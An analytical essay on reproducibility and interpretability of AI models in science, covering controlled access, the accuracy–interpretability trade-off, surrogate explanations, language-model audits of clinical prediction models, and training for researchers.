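The Royal Society proposes controlled access and staged release for materials that are private or could be misused. Under controlled access, only approved researchers can use the material. In a staged release, a developer starts with a small group of users and adds others as the risks become clearer.

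Controlled access removes much of the conflict between privacy and reproducibility, because a few competent outsiders are enough to check a study. OPTIMAM already works this way, and Haibe-Kains and colleagues consider such access the minimum when data cannot be public. They add that privacy does not justify withholding code. Trained models are harder to share safely, since an attacker can sometimes recover information about the training data from a model's parameters. Haibe-Kains and colleagues say that techniques exist to prevent this, but McKinney's team replied that researchers were still working out how to protect vulnerable models.

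Staged release is a less complete answer to misuse, because independent checkers need the same model that a malicious user would want, and they must wait for the developer to give them access. DeepMind's gradual opening of AlphaFold 3 looks like a staged release, but the company had kept the model closed partly for commercial reasons. If the developer alone sets the stages, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is delaying access to prevent misuse or to serve its own interests.

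Controlled access also costs money. Noble describes how health researchers are moving from sending each other data to keeping the data where they are, sometimes in a secure system where approved users run their analyses. To cover the cost of that system, users are charged for access and computing. Companies and well-funded groups can afford these charges, but many early-career researchers cannot, nor can others with small budgets who might want to check a published result.

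## Judging a black-box model, and training people to do it

The Royal Society puts opaque models at the core of the reproducibility problem. But researchers can rerun a model without understanding it, and a transparent model can still rest on a faulty analysis. For *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues trained models to predict which Portuguese pupils would fail their final year of school. Two of the features, absences and past failures, were totals that included the final year itself. This leak made both the simple models and the black boxes look better than they were. The researchers noticed it while exploring the data, before training any models, so they didn't need a readable model to find it.

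The better case for the Society's claim is that opacity hides errors that a rerun and a test score both miss. Suppose a hospital rushes its frailest pneumonia patients into intensive care, and most of them survive. A model trained on the hospital's records will rate such patients as low-risk. It will also score well on a test set from the same hospital, because the test patients had the same treatment. Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, warn that decisions based on such a model could harm the people who most need care. A doctor can spot the mistake if the model is a set of graphs, because the risk falls where it ought to rise. In a neural network the mistake is spread over thousands of parameters, and nobody will see it without checking the model's predictions for this kind of patient.

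Noble adds a psychological reason, arguing that opacity makes it easier for researchers to accept a wrong conclusion, particularly one that matches their hypothesis. People tend to look for a mistake when a result surprises them. If a black box gives the answer they expected, they can't see anything in its workings that might surprise them. On this view, opacity doesn't cause the faulty analysis but makes the fault less likely to be found. Noble cites no study that measures this effect, but it is plausible.

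### Would an interpretable model do as well?

The Royal Society believes that complex models perform best and are the hardest to explain. If so, researchers have to give up some accuracy to get a model they can understand.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that this trade-off is inevitable. Her argument is mainly about structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as age or blood pressure. On such data, she says, neural networks and random forests often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. According to Rudin, a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes is just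 as accurate.

Rudin also argues that interpretability can improve accuracy. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, using messy records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by 1 per cent at most. But because the team could interpret its results, it found false assumptions and problems in the data, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly. Comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset cannot measure this benefit, because nobody repairs the data.

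Later comparisons mostly support her. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes a test on nearly 100 standard datasets, in which using a more explainable model involved no loss of accuracy on almost 70 per cent of them. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained four kinds of model on 25 facts about each patient in a large stroke trial, then tested them on patients who joined the trial later. The models predicted death, and death or dependency, after six months. All the AUCs were between 0.789 and 0.794. Logistic regression tied for the best score on both outcomes, and the neural network had the worst. The corrected civil war studies showed much the same pattern.

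In the other 30 per cent or so of the INSEAD datasets, the simpler model was less accurate. A researcher can only find out whether this is the case by trying both kinds of model, but according to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), most people who use machine learning never try an interpretable one. Reviewers could reasonably ask for an interpretable model as a baseline.

Rudin accepts, however, that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks researchers can build some interpretability into such models without losing accuracy. Deep learning has similar advantages in medical imaging, which is Noble's field, and in protein structure, where no short list of rules predicts as well as AlphaFold. The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability therefore looks real for some of the Society's most impressive examples, but often absent for tabular data about patients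 or countries.

Even a real trade-off between scores does not determine which model to use. In *Disciplining deliberation*, Fazelpour argues that a formal trade-off between accuracy and interpretability does not directly imply a conflict between the values behind them. For example, a biologist who wants to know which genes matter in a disease gains little from an extra point of accuracy if she can't learn that from the model.

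Bell and colleagues tested the other half of the supposed trade-off, whether people understand interpretable models better. They ran two studies with 168 people each. Participants in one study worked in education and looked at the models of failing pupils. Those in the other worked in property and looked at models that predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant saw one black-box model and one interpretable model, in random order. The black box was a random forest, and some participants also saw explanations from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each feature. The interpretable model was either a linear regression with its formula or a decision tree with its diagram.

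Participants had to predict the model's output for a new pupil or house and name the model's most important feature. Overall, there was no statistically significant difference between black-box and interpretable models on either task. Participants found the interpretable models more confusing. Despite detailed instructions, many who saw a decision tree assumed that the feature at the top was the most important, whether or not it was. The black-box models were more accurate only on a measure suited to the policy, the share of correct predictions among the quarter of cases ranked highest.

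These results warn that a diagram may not help people understand a model, but they are weaker evidence about science. Everyone received a ranking of the model's features, so nobody had to work with a black box alone, and some participants misunderstood the second task. Predicting what a model will do is also a different skill from noticing that it is wrong. Rudin's grid engineers knew the subject and had months to study their models, while Bell's participants spent about ten minutes on the survey.

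### Can an explanation method help?

If only a black box will do, researchers can try to explain it afterwards. A common way is to build a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one. For a neural network that diagnoses liver disease, the team would proceed like this:

1. Give the network the blood results of many patients and record its predictions, ignoring the true diagnoses.
2. Train a simple model, such as logistic regression, to reproduce those predictions.
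3. Compare the two models on other patients to see how often they agree.
4. If they agree often enough, read the simple model's weights as an explanation of the network.

Rudin's first objection is that a surrogate never imitates the network perfectly. A surrogate that matches the network on 90 per cent of patients misrepresents it on the other 10 per cent. If it matched the network on every patient, the team could use the surrogate instead.

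Her more serious objection is that two models can agree for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores from COMPAS, found that the simple model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. Similarly, if two enzymes in the liver study usually rise together, the surrogate may give all the weight to one while the network relies on the other, and the team may spend its next grant on the wrong enzyme. Rudin would call such results "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

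Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, have a similar weakness. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. The map shows which pixels matter but not what the network does with them. Researchers who publish only the map for the correct label conceal this problem.

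The Royal Society's report also mentions "glass-box" language models, citing Lengerich and colleagues. But the glass box in that paper is not a language model. *DNAMite* (2024), a paper on predicting survival, defines a glass-box model as one that a collection of simple plots can describe completely. Lengerich and colleagues used generalised additive models, which fit that definition. Such a model works out a patient's risk by adding up separate contributions:

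log-odds of death = baseline + contribution of age + contribution of breathing rate + …

The log-odds express a probability, and each contribution comes from a graph that anyone can inspect. The researchers turned the graphs into text and asked GPT-4 to describe them and point out anything surprising. A follow-up by Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, is also about additive models. This work therefore helps with models that were already readable, but it offers no way to make a language model such as GPT-4 transparent.

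One of the paper's examples shows that a fluent explanation can be wrong. Asked about the average risk of an 82-year-old with pneumonia, GPT-4 found that age contributed 0.29 to the log-odds, converted that alone into a probability, and answered 57.2 per cent. Lengerich and colleagues call the answer correct, but it leaves out the baseline and every other contribution. It would be right only if those added up to zero, which would mean that a patient of neutral age had a 50 per cent chance of dying. If that patient's chance were 10 per cent, the same contribution from age would raise it to about 13 per cent.

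Liu and Yang gave a much newer language model, GPT-6 Astra, a harder test. They made 24 copies of their eight stroke models, each with one planted flaw, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could see only their predictions, and nobody told it that some had planted flaws. It found the flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed copies, or 96 per cent. This weakens the argument that opacity hides errors, since an auditor who can query a black box enough times can find serious faults in it.

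Someone still needs to check the auditor. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, and 60 per cent of the 1,089 reports that a program could check failed the check. Most of the failed reports described real but small irregularities, though 15 per cent of the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. A script by Liu and Yang found all 24 flaws, but they wrote it knowing what kinds of flaw to look for.

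GPT-6 Astra's surrogates reproduced on average 97.6 per cent of the variation in the models' outputs, but they had a median of 128 terms. Rudin cites the old finding that people can keep about seven things in mind, and by that standard a formula with 128 terms is hardly an explanation. Access to the parameters made little difference. For the two neural networks without planted flaws, the surrogates reproduced 95.1 per cent of the variation with the parameters and 94.7 per cent without them.

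### Checking the output instead

In the Royal Society's press release, Noble compares an AI system to a scientific peer, who can offer valuable insights but whose work "you would expect to be able to verify". The comparison is more helpful than the Society's emphasis on opacity. Scientists ask for a colleague's argument and evidence and check them, even though nobody understands how the colleague's brain produced the idea.

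How far this works depends on the kind of output. A mathematical proof is the easiest case. If a model writes its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, mathematicians do not need to know how the model found the proof. They still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intend.

The National Academy of Sciences' *An inflection point for scientific research*, a summary of a forum held with the Royal Society in June 2024, describes Google DeepMind models that forecast the weather 10 to 15 days ahead. These forecasts come without proof, but anyone can compare one with the actual weather two weeks later, and repeat the comparison the next day with a new forecast.

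A clinical prediction is harder to verify. If the liver model gives a patient a 20 per cent chance of disease, that patient's eventual diagnosis can't confirm or refute the figure. The team needs many new patients, preferably from other hospitals, and may wait years for the outcomes. It can't skip this step, as Liu and Yang show, because an accurate description of a model includes any noise the model has learned. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight unaltered stroke models, and only 11 per cent held in the patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 per cent of random pairs of variables. When Liu and Yang first discarded the relationships that failed a check on the training data, 33 per cent of the rest held, about the same as for candidates from an ordinary statistical search.

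This suggests a defence of opaque models as a source of ideas. Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which someone arrives at a hypothesis, from the context of justification, in which scientists establish whether it is true. Eamon Duede, in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), argues that opacity need not matter when a network only leads researchers to a hypothesis that they then justify by other means. If a chemist picks a molecule because a black box ranked it highly, the laboratory test is no less convincing. Rudin partly agrees, since she thinks opaque models can help in discovery, for example by showing what accuracy is achievable. The defence does not cover studies in which the prediction is itself the finding. If a paper claims that a model can forecast civil war, no separate experiment can confirm it, and the only evidence is the model's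 performance on the test set.

Researchers who want a full explanation first may wait a long time. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, says the team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and towards a "more pragmatic vision", with tasks that researchers can test on today's models. If specialists have lowered their aims, a journal can hardly expect a biologist to explain a network completely before publishing.

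### Who makes these judgements

Someone on a research team has to decide whether a simple model would do, whether to believe an explanation and what would count as a check. The Royal Society wants universities and training centres to teach AI literacy in every scientific field, covering what AI tools can do, where they fail and whether they suit a particular problem. Courses in data literacy would teach researchers to manage and curate data. The Society also asks funders and developers to invest in explanation methods for particular fields and for people who aren't AI specialists. Given Bell's results, funders should ask whether such methods help users catch errors, not just whether users like them.

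The Society's other main idea is co-design, in which scientists help design the AI tools they will use. Co-design matters most for errors that only a subject expert would recognise, such as predicting a diagnosis from a drug that doctors prescribe only after making that diagnosis. To bring subject experts and AI specialists together, the Society proposes joint training, mentoring, places to publish and funding across disciplines. It says career incentives currently discourage such collaboration, because working with another field does little for promotion.

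In her 2026 essay, Noble shifts the emphasis from individuals to teams. She thinks scientists who use AI no longer need to know how to program a deep network from scratch, since they can use openly available models. They do need to understand how to design, build and test a model, and to challenge its outputs. But she doubts that each individual needs the full mix of skills. She would rather science copied the private sector, where computer scientists, data managers, subject experts and social scientists design, build and evaluate models together.

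Noble says there are too few skilled computational scientists to pair with subject experts across the whole of science. Broad teams are also expensive, and she expects them mainly where the potential gain is great, so most studies will not have one. A small group with a modest dataset, like the liver team, will still depend on what its own members know. The Society's courses therefore remain necessary even if Noble is right about teams.

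Noble also worries that AI may erode the skill these courses are meant to teach. She cites a study by Michael Gerlich that found a negative correlation between frequent use of AI tools and critical thinking. The correlation doesn't establish that using AI weakens critical thinking, since people less inclined to think critically may use the tools more.

The evidence that training or mixed teams would reduce errors is indirect. Kapoor and Narayanan, both computer scientists, found leaks in political science papers that expert critics in the field had missed. Liu and Yang's script found every planted flaw because its designers knew what to look for. However, detailed instructions did not stop Bell's participants from misreading decision trees, which suggests that a short briefing is not enough. None of these studies compared the error rates of trained and untrained researchers, or of mixed and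 single-discipline teams.

At the 2024 forum, Kim Jelfs of Imperial College London said that chemistry PhD students increasingly learn coding and machine learning, through formal courses and events such as hackathons. For funding, the Society points to UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder, whose Cross-Council Remit Agreement governs proposals that span several disciplines. That agreement predates the Society's report, so applicants could already use it.
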